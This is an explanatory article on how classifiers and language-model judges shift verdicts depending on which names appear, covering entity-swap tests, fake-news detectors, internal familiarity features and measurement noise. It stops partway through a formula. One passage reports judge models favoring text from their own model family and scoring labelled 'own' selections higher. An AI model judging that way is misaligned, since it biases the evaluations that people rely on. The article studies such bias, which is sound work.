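# Named-entity shortcuts: when AI models judge content by who is mentioned

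## What does it mean to judge content by who is mentioned?

Websites, journals and AI companies use software to flag abusive comments, mark essays, check claims and compare chatbot answers. The software's judgments should depend on the content, but they can also depend on whose name appears in the text. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell showed this in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019) by running one short sentence through two models and changing only the singer named at the end. One model scored toxicity from 0 to 1, and the other scored sentiment from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive).

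| Singer named after "I hate" | Sentiment score | Toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Rihanna | −0.60 | 0.69 |
| Taylor Swift | −0.40 | 0.74 |
| Justin Timberlake | −0.30 | 0.90 |
| Katy Perry | −0.10 | 0.80 |

A site that hid every comment with a toxicity score of 0.75 or more would hide the ones about Timberlake and Perry and leave up the other two. The sentence about Rihanna has the lowest toxicity score of the four but the most negative sentiment score, so the two models give different results for which sentence is worst.

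### The basic terms

A named entity is a person, organisation, brand, place or group that a text refers to by name. An entity swap replaces one name with another of the same kind and leaves the rest of the text unchanged, as in the table. The swap effect is the resulting change in score or verdict.

Both models in the table were classifiers, which return a score for a fixed category. Judge models, which are language models asked to score, rank or classify content, now do much of this work. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, notes that in 2026 leading economics journals began using an automated refereeing service, Refine.ink, to check the technical quality of submissions before publication.

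A reward model also judges responses, but it is used during training. It takes a request and a response and returns a single score for how good the response is. Developers train it on people's choices between pairs of responses, then adjust another model to produce responses that score higher. A name effect in a reward model can therefore change how the other model behaves, rather than only distorting a verdict as it would in a judge model.

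*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. A model takes a named-entity shortcut when it uses a name as a cue for its verdict in a task where the name should not count. Such a model can still be accurate on a test. Suppose that most of the test comments mentioning a certain politician are abusive. A classifier that relies on the politician's name will score well on the test, but it will also flag a polite comment about the same politician.

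The property that such a classifier lacks is counterfactual invariance: the verdict stays the same when an irrelevant feature of the input changes. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give it a formal definition. Let $X$ be the text, $f$ the model, and $Z$ the thing that should not influence the verdict. Write $X(z)$ for the text as it would have been had $Z$ taken the value $z$, with all else fixed. The model is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

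$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$$

for every pair of values $z$ and $z'$ (strictly, outside a set of cases with probability zero). The equation covers all values, so equal scores for four singers would not establish it, while the unequal scores in the table are enough to break it.

An entity swap produces one such pair of texts, though the pair is often only approximate. In an example from Veitch and colleagues, a model predicts a film review's star rating from its wording, and $Z$ is the film's genre. Changing "Adam Sandler", a comedy actor, to "Hugh Grant", a romance actor, stands in for changing the genre, but a real review of a romance would differ from a review of a comedy in many other words too.

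Strict equality also makes little sense for written answers, because two answers can differ in wording and give the same advice. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) instead require only that the answers' conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone follow approximately the same distribution under both versions of a request.

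### Three roles of a name

In the singer sentences, the name refers to the subject of the text, meaning the person or thing the text is about. A brand being reviewed or a group being discussed is also a subject in this sense.

The name can also be that of the text's author or source. It may appear only outside the text, in a byline, a filename or a source label, which states who wrote or published the text or how reliable that source is. Popov, for example, sent judge models identical documents under filenames such as "Document_from_Chen" and "Document_from_ChatGPT". A label can also identify a group instead of an individual. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compares how far four language models agreed with the same statements when they were attributed to different authors. All four agreed less when the author was "a person from China" instead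 of "a person", and the drop was largest for DeepSeek's Chinese model.

The remaining role is the person asking, or a person the request describes. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) distinguish the two in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*. First-person fairness concerns the user, whose name a chatbot may have stored from an earlier conversation. Third-person fairness concerns people whom a system ranks, such as job applicants. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) argue that a model could pass every third-person test and still give some users worse medical advice or more hedged career guidance, so a score on one kind of fairness cannot replace a score on the other. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 has a separate heading for a first-person fairness evaluation.

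Whether a prompt refers to the user or to someone else matters even when no name changes. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) examines sycophancy, the tendency of a model to go along with a user's mistaken belief. Models went along more often when the prompt presented the belief as the user's own ("I") than as someone else's ("they"). The two wordings also produced nearly unrelated patterns inside the model. A result about people described in a prompt may therefore not hold for the user.

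In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) compared two of the roles by giving 11 language models short scenarios from ten fields, including hiring, lending and healthcare. They measured the flip rate, the share of decisions that changed after a swap. Changing the name or other identity markers of the person described ("James Smith" to "Jamal Washington") flipped 2.2% of decisions on average. Changing the credentials behind a piece of evidence ("Harvard Medical School" to "community college") flipped 5.8%.

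In a control test, trivial edits such as different punctuation or a synonym flipped about 5% of decisions, so the average for personal names is below that noise level and the average for credentials is barely above it. The difference between the roles is clear only in some fields. In finance, credential swaps flipped 22.6% of investment recommendations, while identity swaps flipped under 5% of decisions in all ten fields. If a bank swapped its loan applicants' names and found no effect, it would therefore learn very little about how its model treats a forecast from a famous analyst.

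### When a name may count

A swap effect is a fault only if the name is irrelevant to the task, and the person who sets the task has to decide whether it is. Veitch and colleagues likewise leave it to each analyst to judge whether a dependence is spurious for a particular use.

Demir and colleagues created a scheme for labelling whether a word for race or gender should change the answer to a request. They built 2,582 pairs of requests that differ only in such a word, and a language model sorted the pairs under a policy that domain experts had helped to develop. The model marked 1,737 pairs as invariant, meaning that both versions should get the same answer, as with cooking instructions for a Black or a white user. It marked 379 as dependent, meaning that correct answers have to differ, as with a request for notable female or male film-makers. It marked the other 466 as agnostic, meaning that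 the answers may be the same or different, as with advice before a blind date.

To call a pair dependent, the labeller had to cite the specific content that would differ. The same rule works for names, so anyone who thinks a name should change a verdict ought to be able to state the fact that the name adds. This does not settle every dispute, and Demir and colleagues concede that their labels rest on contestable views about when context should matter.

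The singer sentences are an easy case under this test. Toxicity concerns how hostile a comment is, and replacing "Justin Timberlake" with "Rihanna" doesn't change that. A moderation policy could justify different scores for some names if it protected private individuals more than celebrities, but all four people here are celebrities.

Prabhakaran and colleagues assume that scores should not depend on names, but they offer "He is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" as an exception. These comparisons depend on what readers know about the two men, so a sentiment model that gave both sentences the same score would clearly miss their meaning. That does not mean the name "Hitler" should carry a negative value wherever it occurs. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) reports how language models rated the sentiment that a sentence expressed towards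 a named person. With the sentences held fixed, Hitler's name scored −0.81, and that of Giovanni Falcone, an Italian judge who fought organised crime, scored +0.14. A model asked to report the attitude in a sentence should not add the world's opinion of the person named.

Film reviews fall in between, because a company may use the same model on the same text for different purposes. If it wants the best guess at a star rating, it may have good reason to use the genre that an actor's name suggests, as long as future reviews resemble past ones. It has no such reason if it wants to know what this reviewer thought of this film.

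Brands raise the same difficulty. If a judge model has to say which of two washing machines will last longer, and the descriptions give only price and colour, the manufacturer's repair record is real evidence, and the model can reach it only through the brand name. If the descriptions also included the results of a ten-year durability test, the name should lose most of its weight. If the question were which description is clearer, the name should have no weight. The name should influence the judgment only as far as the manufacturer's record bears on the question, but a model may respond to a brand's fame, which is different from its reliability.

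A publisher's record is harder still to judge, because it bears on whether to believe the evidence at all. A reader who has two thin reports and no way to check them may reasonably trust the one from the outlet with fewer retractions. In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) adopt a rule that reliability labels may change a fact-checker's confidence but not its verdict. They present this as a design choice and call other rules defensible, such as declining to answer when every source is unreliable. No such rule would excuse a model that switches from "supported" to "refuted" because every label was lowered while the evidence stayed the same.

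The finance result from Basu and Chakraborty looks less clear-cut in this light. In one of their scenarios, a company's revenue, growth and valuation stay fixed while the analyst changes from "JP Morgan's top analyst" to "a retail investor blog", and the model's recommendation changes from buy to hold. Basu and Chakraborty count that as bias, which is right if the task is to assess the stated figures. But if the analyst's opinion is part of the evidence, it is sensible to give the blog somewhat less weight, and part of the 22.6% may be ordinary caution about sources.

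### Effects that resemble a name shortcut

Judge models often return different scores for exactly the same input. In Popov's experiment, a typical label changed the score by 0.1 to 0.2 points out of 10, but when Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored the same document under the same filename repeatedly, its scores mostly ranged from about half a point below their average to 0.7 above it. Comparing one call under each of two filenames would therefore reveal almost nothing about the label's effect, so Popov made 152 calls for every combination of judge, document and filename. Eloundou and colleagues similarly note that a striking difference between a chatbot's answers to two users may be due to chance.

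A judge model may also show self-preference, favoring text from its own model family because of how the text reads, even when no name appears. Popov tested this on 90 texts written by language models. GPT-6.1 Sol scored unlabelled texts from its own family about 0.34 points higher than the judge's severity and the writer's general quality would predict. It gave those same texts only 0.02 points more when a filename credited its own family instead of a rival. Removing names would therefore leave the larger effect in place.

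Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison. Ten language models each chose 20 story elements from a pool of 200 ready-made sentences, then judged the selections. Without labels, self-preference nearly disappeared once the analysis controlled for selection quality and judge severity and excluded two judges that barely distinguished one selection from another. Labelling a selection "your own selection" rather than "another language model" raised its score by 0.29 to 0.57 points on a seven-point scale, regardless of which model had made it. The labels named no particular model, so a model's reputation cannot explain the difference.

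Finally, a name can stop a system without any learned association. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT broke off its response whenever "David Mayer" came up. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) traced the behavior to a hard-coded filter, a fixed rule in the software around the model. The filter also blocked the name of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI over false claims that ChatGPT made about him. An entity swap in the app would have shown a total failure for Hood and none for most other people, but the same swap through OpenAI's programming interface would have shown no such failure, because the filter did not operate there. Developers can fix this kind of fault without retraining the model. OpenAI lifted the block on "David Mayer" within days and said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake.

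## Why do models learn to use names as evidence?

Someone wrote the rule that blocked "David Mayer". A classifier that trusts posts about a particular politician instead learned to do so in training, because trusting them lowered its error on the training examples.

### How training rewards a name

To train a model to tell real news posts from fake ones, for example, people first label several thousand posts. The model gives each post a probability of being real, and the training program computes a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. The loss is 0.03 if that probability was 0.97, 0.69 if it was 0.5, and 3.51 if it was 0.03. The program then changes the model's weights slightly to lower the average loss, and repeats this many times.

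If posts containing a certain word are real more often than other posts, a larger weight on that word lowers the training loss, regardless of why the word and the label go together. This is true for both "spokesperson" and "Trump".

Zhu, Sheng and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing to the Future*, found a strong correlation between a name and whether posts were real on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform. Between 2010 and 2017, 97% of the posts naming Donald Trump were real. A model that could use only the name would have an average loss of 0.69 on these posts if it always gave a 0.5 probability that a post was real, and only 0.13 if it always gave 0.97, so training moves it towards 0.97. In 2018, only 33% of the posts naming Trump were real. A model that still gave 0.97 would have had an average loss of 2.36 on them, more than three times the loss from giving 0.5.

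A working detector also uses the rest of the post. The name and the text are easiest to combine as log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability that the post is real, because independent evidence adds on that scale. Suppose that real and fake posts are equally common, that the name and the text are independent given the label, and that a hypothetical text feature is right 80% of the time. When that feature indicates "false", it contributes $\ln(0.2/0.8) = -1.39$. The name contributes $\ln(0.97/0.03) = +3.48$ at the older share and $\ln(0.33/0.67) = -0.71$ at the 2018 share.

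| Post whose text points to "false" | Text | Name | Total | Probability of "real" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No name | −1.39 | 0 | −1.4 | 0.20 |
| Names Trump, 2010–2017 share | −1.39 | +3.48 | +2.1 | 0.89 |
| Names Trump, 2018 share | −1.39 | −0.71 | −2.1 | 0.11 |

A detector trained on the older posts and used in 2018 would still add 3.48 to the log-odds because of the name. It would give the post a 0.89 probability of being real, while the 2018 figures support 0.11. The text cue would have to be right more than 97% of the time to outweigh the name.

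The 97% comes from 29 posts, 28 of them real. If one more had been fake, the share would have been 93% and the name's contribution about 2.6. Most names are rare in any dataset, so extreme shares often arise by chance. All eight posts naming the footballer Lionel Messi in the same period were real. Because none were fake, increasing the weight on his name always lowers the loss a little further. The weight stops growing only when training ends or if the developer has penalized large weights.

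### How the link between a name and a label changes

Zhu and colleagues listed ten names as examples. Six of them show how differently the shares moved.

| Name | Posts, 2010–2017 | Real | Posts, 2018 | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 29 | 97% | 144 | 33% |
| Lionel Messi | 8 | 100% | 95 | 11% |
| McDonald's | 24 | 46% | 53 | 0% |
| Apple | 66 | 38% | 86 | 26% |
| Huawei | 21 | 100% | 43 | 77% |
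| Nanjing | 158 | 31% | 51 | 92% |

A general rise in fake posts cannot explain the falls, because the share of real posts in the dataset rose from 75% in the earlier period to about 80% in 2018. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common such large shifts are.

Names line up with labels partly because people who build rumour-detection datasets often collect many posts about the same event. *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks* (2022) describes 80 posts about a single event, all labelled "True", of which 78 contained the name of the American actor Paul Walker. If a researcher splits such a dataset at random, near-copies of the same post end up in both the training data and the test data. A detector can then score well by recognising the actor's name, and the shortcut won't show up in the test results.

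The fault is serious in some datasets and almost absent in others. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (2024) checked for it by training a simple classifier only on when each item appeared. Timing strongly predicted the label in two widely used Twitter datasets and three collections of longer texts. The problem was milder in two more datasets, and in the rest timing was little better than guessing.

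Splitting the data by date exposes the problem. Zhu and colleagues trained their detectors on Weibo posts up to 2017 and tested them on posts from 2018. *Drift Happens* (2026) extends this to a grid, in which the entry $M_{ij}$ is the performance of a model trained on all data up to period $i$ and tested on period $j$. The cells where $j$ is later than $i$ show how well the model does on data from after its training period.

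Murayama, Wakamiya and Aramaki (2021), in *Mitigation of Diachronic Bias in Fake News Detection Dataset*, had already described the dependence on a dataset's period, which they called diachronic bias. They found it especially in proper nouns, including people's names. The link between names and labels can also break without any passage of time. Wei, Zhang and colleagues, in *Cross-Domain Fake News Detection based on Dual-Granularity Adversarial Training*, report that it varies from one subject area of news to another.

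### ENDEF: modelling the name in order to discard it

Zhu and colleagues drew a causal graph with two routes from the names in a post ($E$) to its label ($Y$). On the direct route, $E \to Y$, a name is correlated with "real" or "fake" regardless of what the post says about the person. On the other route, $E \to P \to Y$, the name is part of the post's content ($P$), which bears on whether the post is true. Ordinary detectors mix the two. ENDEF, short for entity debiasing framework, aims to remove the effect of the direct route and keep that of the other. Deleting every name would also remove the correlation, but it would take out part of the post's content.

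During training, ENDEF runs two models side by side. One receives only the list of names in the post and returns a score $r_E$. The other is an ordinary detector, which reads the whole post, names included, and returns a score $r_P$. The combined prediction is

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(0.8\,r_P + 0.2\,r_E)$$

where $\sigma$ turns log-odds into a probability (here, of being fake). The total loss is the loss on $\hat{y}$ plus 0.2 times the loss of the names-only model on its own predictions. The second term makes the names-only model learn the link between names and labels as well as it can.

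Each training post corrects the ordinary detector in proportion to the gap between $\hat{y}$ and the true label. When the names already predict the label, that gap is smaller, so the post does less to teach the detector to use them. After training, ENDEF discards the names-only model and classifies new posts using $\sigma(r_P)$ alone.

Zhu and colleagues added ENDEF to five existing detectors and measured macro F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to performance on real and fake items. On the 2018 Weibo posts, scores rose by 1.1 to 2.6 points, for example from 76.0 to 77.1 for a detector built on the language model BERT. On GossipCop, an English dataset, they rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points. GossipCop items are about five times as long as the Weibo posts, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that longer texts contain more evidence besides names. They also ran the detectors on ten months of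 data from their own fake-news detection system, where real items outnumbered fake ones by 40 to 1. The F1 score for fake items rose by 1.1% to 6.5% in relative terms, though one detector's overall accuracy fell slightly.

These gains are consistent but small. In an earlier experiment that Zhu and colleagues cite, detectors lost about 10% of their performance when researchers split the data by date instead of at random. Either names cause only a minor part of that loss, or ENDEF removes only part of the reliance on names. The second is quite possible, since the remaining detector still receives every name as input and nothing forces it to ignore them. Zhu and colleagues also randomly deleted or masked some words and names during training, but did not report the separate effect of doing so. They did not swap names in otherwise identical posts, so it is unclear how much a post's score still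 depended on the person named.

The graph also rests on the assumption that the direct route is worth removing. That was right for Trump, but posts naming Huawei were mostly real in both periods, and a detector that ignores this loses some accuracy. ENDEF removes both stable and unstable correlations because nobody can tell during training which will last. Another approach is to predict the changes. Hu, Sheng and colleagues observed in *Learn over Past, Evolve for Future* that news events on the same topic can follow recognisable patterns over time, and proposed using those patterns to choose training examples closer to future news.

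### Later work on shortcuts in misinformation detection

Names are one of many cues that a detector can learn in this way. *Truth over Tricks* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven detectors on 16 datasets, examining cues such as sentiment, tone and word choice, but not names. In one set of experiments, a language model rewrote every item in one of two ways, for instance in simple or complex words. In the training data, real items were written one way and fake items the other, and the test data reversed this.

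When the planted cue was word choice, the average accuracy of a detector built on the language model DeBERTa and trained on these data fell from 80.2% to 6.4%. Guessing would have done far better, so the detector must have been relying on the cue, which led it to the wrong answer. In a related test, Wan and colleagues planted positive or negative sentiment, and the detector's accuracy on ordinary sentiment classification rose by up to 26.7%, although nobody had trained it for that task. Three detectors trained on the same data but designed to resist bias scored only between 6.8% and 16.1% on the word-choice test.

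Mistral and Llama 3, two general-purpose language models not trained on these labels, hardly changed in the same test. But they were weak detectors to begin with, scoring 53.9% and 58.8%.

Wan and colleagues' remedy is to have a language model paraphrase each text, both before training the detector and before asking it to judge. This brought the DeBERTa detector's accuracy back up from 6.4% to 56.9%, still well below its original level. It probably would not help with names, because a faithful paraphrase normally keeps them. The experiment is also weak evidence about how authorship affects detectors. Accuracy fell only slightly when texts were rewritten in the voice of a young or old, male or female author, but expert readers could barely tell which kind of author a rewrite was meant to imitate.

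In *Enhancing Disinformation Detection with Explainable AI and Named Entity Replacement*, González Silot, Martínez Cámara and colleagues (2025) used feature attribution to examine a classifier of COVID-19 tweets. They found that "Rwanda", "Tanzania" and "Netflix" were among the most influential words, which they explain by such names being rare in the data and sometimes appearing mostly under one label. The classifier had an F1 score of 98.5 on test tweets from its own dataset, but only 31.5 and 55.0 on two other collections of COVID-19 tweets. It had also learned from web links and other noise in the tweets, so it is unclear how much of the drop is due to names.

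### What language models absorb before anyone asks them to judge

The steadiness of Mistral and Llama 3 offers limited reassurance about names, because Wan and colleagues invented their pairings for the experiment. The two models could not have learned those pairings beforehand, but they had certainly been trained on text containing famous names.

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The loss has the same form as in fake-news detection, with the next word in place of the label. "Basketball" often follows "Michael Jordan plays", so connecting the two lowers the model's loss. The model can learn to connect a name with praise, scandal or expertise in the same way, without anyone labeling the text. It keeps those connections when a developer later uses it as a judge. They would explain why language models gave different sentiment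 scores to Hitler and Falcone in otherwise identical sentences, although that experiment did not trace the scores back to training text.

Some evidence links such memories to names in a task similar to judging. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) tested whether models could tell if one statement follows from another. Replacing the original names with general types or other real names significantly changed the behavior of all three models tested. The results also depended on whether the new names were common or rare in ordinary text, even though the statements containing them were new in both cases. The more text about someone a model had been trained on, the worse it was at drawing new inferences about them. The paper concludes that names work like index entries, which a model uses to retrieve what it has memorised instead of working from the given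 statement.

Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced a similar effect in *LiveFact*, a benchmark in which models check claims about recent news against supplied evidence. They trained a model on the benchmark's own answers, which raised its accuracy on those claims from 77.0% to 99.9%. They then replaced the names in the claims and evidence with invented ones, such as "Wannetta" for "Trump". The evidence still supported the same verdicts, but accuracy dropped to 84.8%, so part of what the model had memorised depended on the names. It had probably memorised other features of the claims too, since its accuracy was still above the original 77.0%.

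Pretraining stops at a cutoff date, so a language model's associations go out of date much as a fake-news detector's do. There is some evidence of this in models' internal states. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal state, to recognise facts that had changed since the cutoff, such as who holds a position. Across six models, the probe ranked a changed fact above an unchanged one 80% to 93% of the time. When the questions also covered years before the cutoff, its score rose to between 94% and 98%, because it could rely partly on the year in the question. The probe shows only that the information is present, and a model may still answer as if nothing had changed.

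### Internal features for familiar names

Models also encode whether a name is familiar. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal state into a small number of active features, to look for features that were active for one group and inactive for the other.

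Ferrando and colleagues found features that distinguished known from unknown names across all four kinds of name. One was active on "Michael Jordan", and another on the misspelled "Michael Joordan". They then raised the features artificially to test whether they affect behavior. With the unknown-name feature raised, the smaller Gemma model refused to answer almost every question, and it could decline to answer about a famous basketball player. With the known-name feature raised, it sometimes invented facts about players who do not exist. The features also made later parts of the model pay more attention to familiar names and less to unfamiliar ones. The effects on refusal were similar but weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1.

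In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) report a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from October 2024. They found that "can't answer" features are active by default when a user asks something, and that features for known names suppress them. The model said it could find no record of Michael Batkin when asked which sport he plays. When the researchers switched on the known-name features, it named a seemingly random sport.

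This mechanism can fail when the model recognizes a name but lacks the requested fact. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Several known-name features were active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. For Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the model declined without any suppression. Lindsey and colleagues had to alter the features by large amounts to get these effects. Activating the unknown-name features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan. They think they have found only part of the mechanism.

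Neither team asked a model to judge anything. Their experiments show that some models from 2024 have internal features that track whether a name is familiar, and that these features affect whether the models answer and, in the models Ferrando and colleagues studied, how much they draw on the name. It is a plausible inference that the same features also influence judgments. If a model pays more attention to a familiar name, it could give a famous author's essay more credit or choose the better-known of two similar products, and reinforcement learning could then amplify that preference. To test this, researchers would have to alter these features while a model scores a fixed text and see whether the score changes.

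Even then, familiarity could explain only part of a name effect, because two equally famous names can shift a model's judgment in opposite directions. That difference has to come from what the model has learned about each of them.

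## How does an entity-swap test work, and how can it mislead?

An entity swap can show whether a name affects a model's verdicts without access to the model's internals. In 2019, Prabhakaran and colleagues turned such swaps into a general method, which they called Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis. It needs no human judgments of the texts because it compares a model's scores with each other rather than with a correct answer.

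The first step is to choose texts like those the model will judge in practice. Prabhakaran and colleagues took 1,000 random comments from each of four collections: Facebook comments on posts by politicians, Facebook comments on posts by other public figures, Reddit comments, and posts from the fitness forum Fitocracy. Each comment had at most 50 words and contained a pronoun such as "he" or "she".

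The researchers put the names where the pronoun had been. Searching for comments that already contained certain names would have tilted the sample towards topics people associate with those names. The names came from a list of controversial people, which the researchers compiled based on how often users edited Wikipedia pages. Such names probably carry strong associations, which makes an effect easier to find, but the effect may be larger than it would be for most names.

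A program then put every name into every slot, and the toxicity and sentiment models scored each version.

### Four measures and a worked example

Let $x$ be a text with its original pronoun, $x_n$ the same text with name $n$ in place of the pronoun, and $f$ the model's score. Prabhakaran and colleagues defined three measures for scores and one for labels. The last column applies them to the toxicity scores of the four singer sentences, which are 0.90 (Timberlake), 0.80 (Perry), 0.74 (Swift) and 0.69 (Rihanna).

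| Measure | Definition | Singer example |
|---|---|---|
| Score sensitivity (ScoreSens) | For one name, the average of $f(x_n) - f(x)$ over all texts | +0.12, +0.02, −0.04, −0.09 |
| Score deviation (ScoreDev) | The standard deviation of $f(x_n)$ across names, averaged over texts | 0.08 |
| Score range (ScoreRange) | The highest $f(x_n)$ minus the lowest, averaged over texts | 0.21 |
| Label distance (LabelDist) | Of the texts flagged with the pronoun or the name, the share flagged with only one of them, averaged over names | 0.5 |

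The range is 0.90 − 0.69 = 0.21. The mean score is 0.7825, the squared distances from it average 0.0061, and the square root of that is 0.08. Calculating score sensitivity also requires the score for the sentence with a pronoun, which Prabhakaran and colleagues did not publish, so the table uses an assumed score of 0.78.

At the earlier threshold of 0.75, the model would flag the sentence with the pronoun and the ones about Timberlake and Perry. The label distance is therefore 0 for these two names and 1 for Swift and Rihanna, for an average of 0.5.

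Each measure has a weakness. Score sensitivity can be zero for a name that raises half the scores and lowers the other half. The range can grow but not shrink as a tester adds names, so a range from four names is not comparable with one from forty. Label distance excludes texts flagged in neither version, so it can be much larger than the flip rate. If a model flags 100 of 1,000 comments, and inserting a name removes 10 flags and adds 10 others, the label distance is 20/110, or 0.18, but the flip rate is 2%.

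In the actual experiment, the toxicity range averaged between 0.10 and 0.12 in each of the four collections, about half the range for the singers. The sentiment range averaged between 0.36 and 0.42, on a scale twice as wide. On Reddit comments, some names raised the toxicity score by more than 0.03 on average, and others lowered it by almost 0.02. Names had more influence on comments that contained few other signs of toxicity.

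The label distance was between 0.10 and 0.40, depending on the threshold. Prabhakaran and colleagues take this to mean that roughly 10% to 40% of the comments a model flags could change label. If a model flags only a minority of comments, the share of all comments that change would be smaller.

### Entropy for models that return labels

Many language models return a label such as "negative", "neutral" or "positive" instead of a score. For this case, *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* introduces a measure of inconsistency based on entropy, which is zero when every name gets the same label and rises as the labels become more evenly mixed. If $p_{i\ell}$ is the share of names that get label $\ell$ in sentence $i$, and there are $m$ sentences, then

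$$IC = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} H_i, \qquad H_i = -\sum_{\ell} p_{i\ell}\log_2 p_{i\ell}$$

At a threshold of 0.75, the model labels the sentences naming two of the four singers "toxic" and the other two "not toxic". The entropy is −(0.5 × −1 + 0.5 × −1) = 1 bit, the maximum for two labels. At 0.70, it labels three sentences "toxic" and the entropy is 0.81 bits. At 0.65, it labels all four "toxic" and the entropy is zero, although the scores still differ as much as before.

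Entropy doesn't show which names benefit, and it can be close to zero even when a model singles out one person. If 1,318 of the experiment's 1,319 politicians got "neutral" in every sentence and the same one always got "negative", the entropy would be only 0.009 bits. A tester who reports entropy should therefore also report each name's average result.

### Sentences that fit only one person

A swap can make a sentence false or absurd, and a model may change its verdict for that reason. The politician experiment therefore included a check of each sentence for events or job titles that identified the original person, and for other people or organisations whose relationship with that person would not fit someone else.

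They rejected a sentence about Angela Merkel negotiating a coalition with Germany's Social Democrats, because a foreign politician could not do that. They also rejected one that called Christine Lagarde the director of the IMF, and one that used "Merkozy", a nickname for Merkel and Nicolas Sarkozy. They kept 450 sentences and wrote a male and a female version of each by hand, changing "his speech" to "her speech" where necessary.

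Some accepted sentences still contained clues. One says that someone recommended that Mussolini and Hitler "develop closer ties". Replacing Mussolini with a living politician makes the sentence impossible, and Hitler's name can still influence the sentiment. Another says that José Manuel Barroso's decision to meet a dictator will damage the EU's reputation, which makes sense only for someone who represents the EU. If labels change in sentences like these, the names may not be the cause. Testers can catch such cases by reading a sample of the finished texts, not just the templates.

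Automatic substitution allows much larger tests, but with less care over each swap. In *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity*, Barriere and Cifuentes (2024) used software to find people's names in 8,891 English tweets and replace them with common names from different countries, making 50 random versions of each tweet per country. They note that the software can get gender wrong, because "Claude" can be a man's or a woman's name and "Jane" can be a man's surname.

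Barriere and Cifuentes also found that one of the models labelled more tweets negative after the swap for all 15 countries they list. The increase was 5.4% for British names and 7.9% for Indian names. They suspect that the swaps made the tweets slightly unnatural. If so, most of the 7.9% increase comes from the swap itself, and the relevant figure is the gap of about 2.5 points between Indian and British names. Score sensitivity has a similar problem, since replacing a pronoun with any name may change the score. Comparing names with one another is safer than comparing them with the original text.

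### Names that differ in several ways

Swapping Angela Merkel for a little-known man from another country changes fame, gender and nationality as well as politics, and any of these could cause a difference in score. The politician experiment balanced its names across countries and political positions as far as possible, but could not also balance gender. Three quarters of the politicians were men, rising to 90% on the far right. If far-right politicians scored lower, part of the reason could be that more of them were men.

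To check for this, the researchers gave each politician a fictional counterpart with the same gender, birth year and country. Any difference between the fictional groups cannot come from the politicians' reputations. But the invented names remove both fame and politics, so this control can't separate their effects. Separating them would require comparing real politicians who are about equally famous but have different views.

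A model may also treat one name differently from others in the same group. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, had language models rate patients' pain from 0 to 10. In one part of the experiment, only the patient's name suggested race and sex, and each group had two names. Google's Gemma 3 rated the other patients' pain 0.133 points higher on average than that of Greg Baker, one of the two white men. For Todd Walsh, the other white man, the difference was only 0.010. If Baker had been the only white man in the test, the result would have looked like a small bias against white men.

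### The noise floor

Judge models can score the same input differently because they generate words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. The noise floor is how often a verdict changes when a tester repeats the same input. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that verdicts from language-model judges changed in 13.6% of cases on average at a temperature of 1.0. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), the temperature was 0, which should remove most of the randomness, but the rate still ranged from 0.13% for one judge to between 5% and 10% for another.

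Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured the floor for models that make medical decisions. They ran each of 16 invented cases ten times, unchanged, and compared every pair of runs. For their main model, 8.7% of the pairs disagreed overall, ranging from 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. Across six models, the overall floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, so a tester can't use a floor measured for another model or another kind of decision.

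In an earlier pilot with four cases, describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid changed 6 of 24 decisions, but repeating the original description changed 5 of 24. Without that repeat, the 6 changes would have looked like a serious bias.

A flip rate close to the floor does not prove that a name has no effect, however. Bellibatlu and colleagues show why for yes-or-no verdicts. If the model answers "yes" to a text with probability $p_1$ under one name and $p_2$ under the other, the expected flip rate is

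$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[2p_1(1-p_1) + 2p_2(1-p_2)\right] + (p_2-p_1)^2$$

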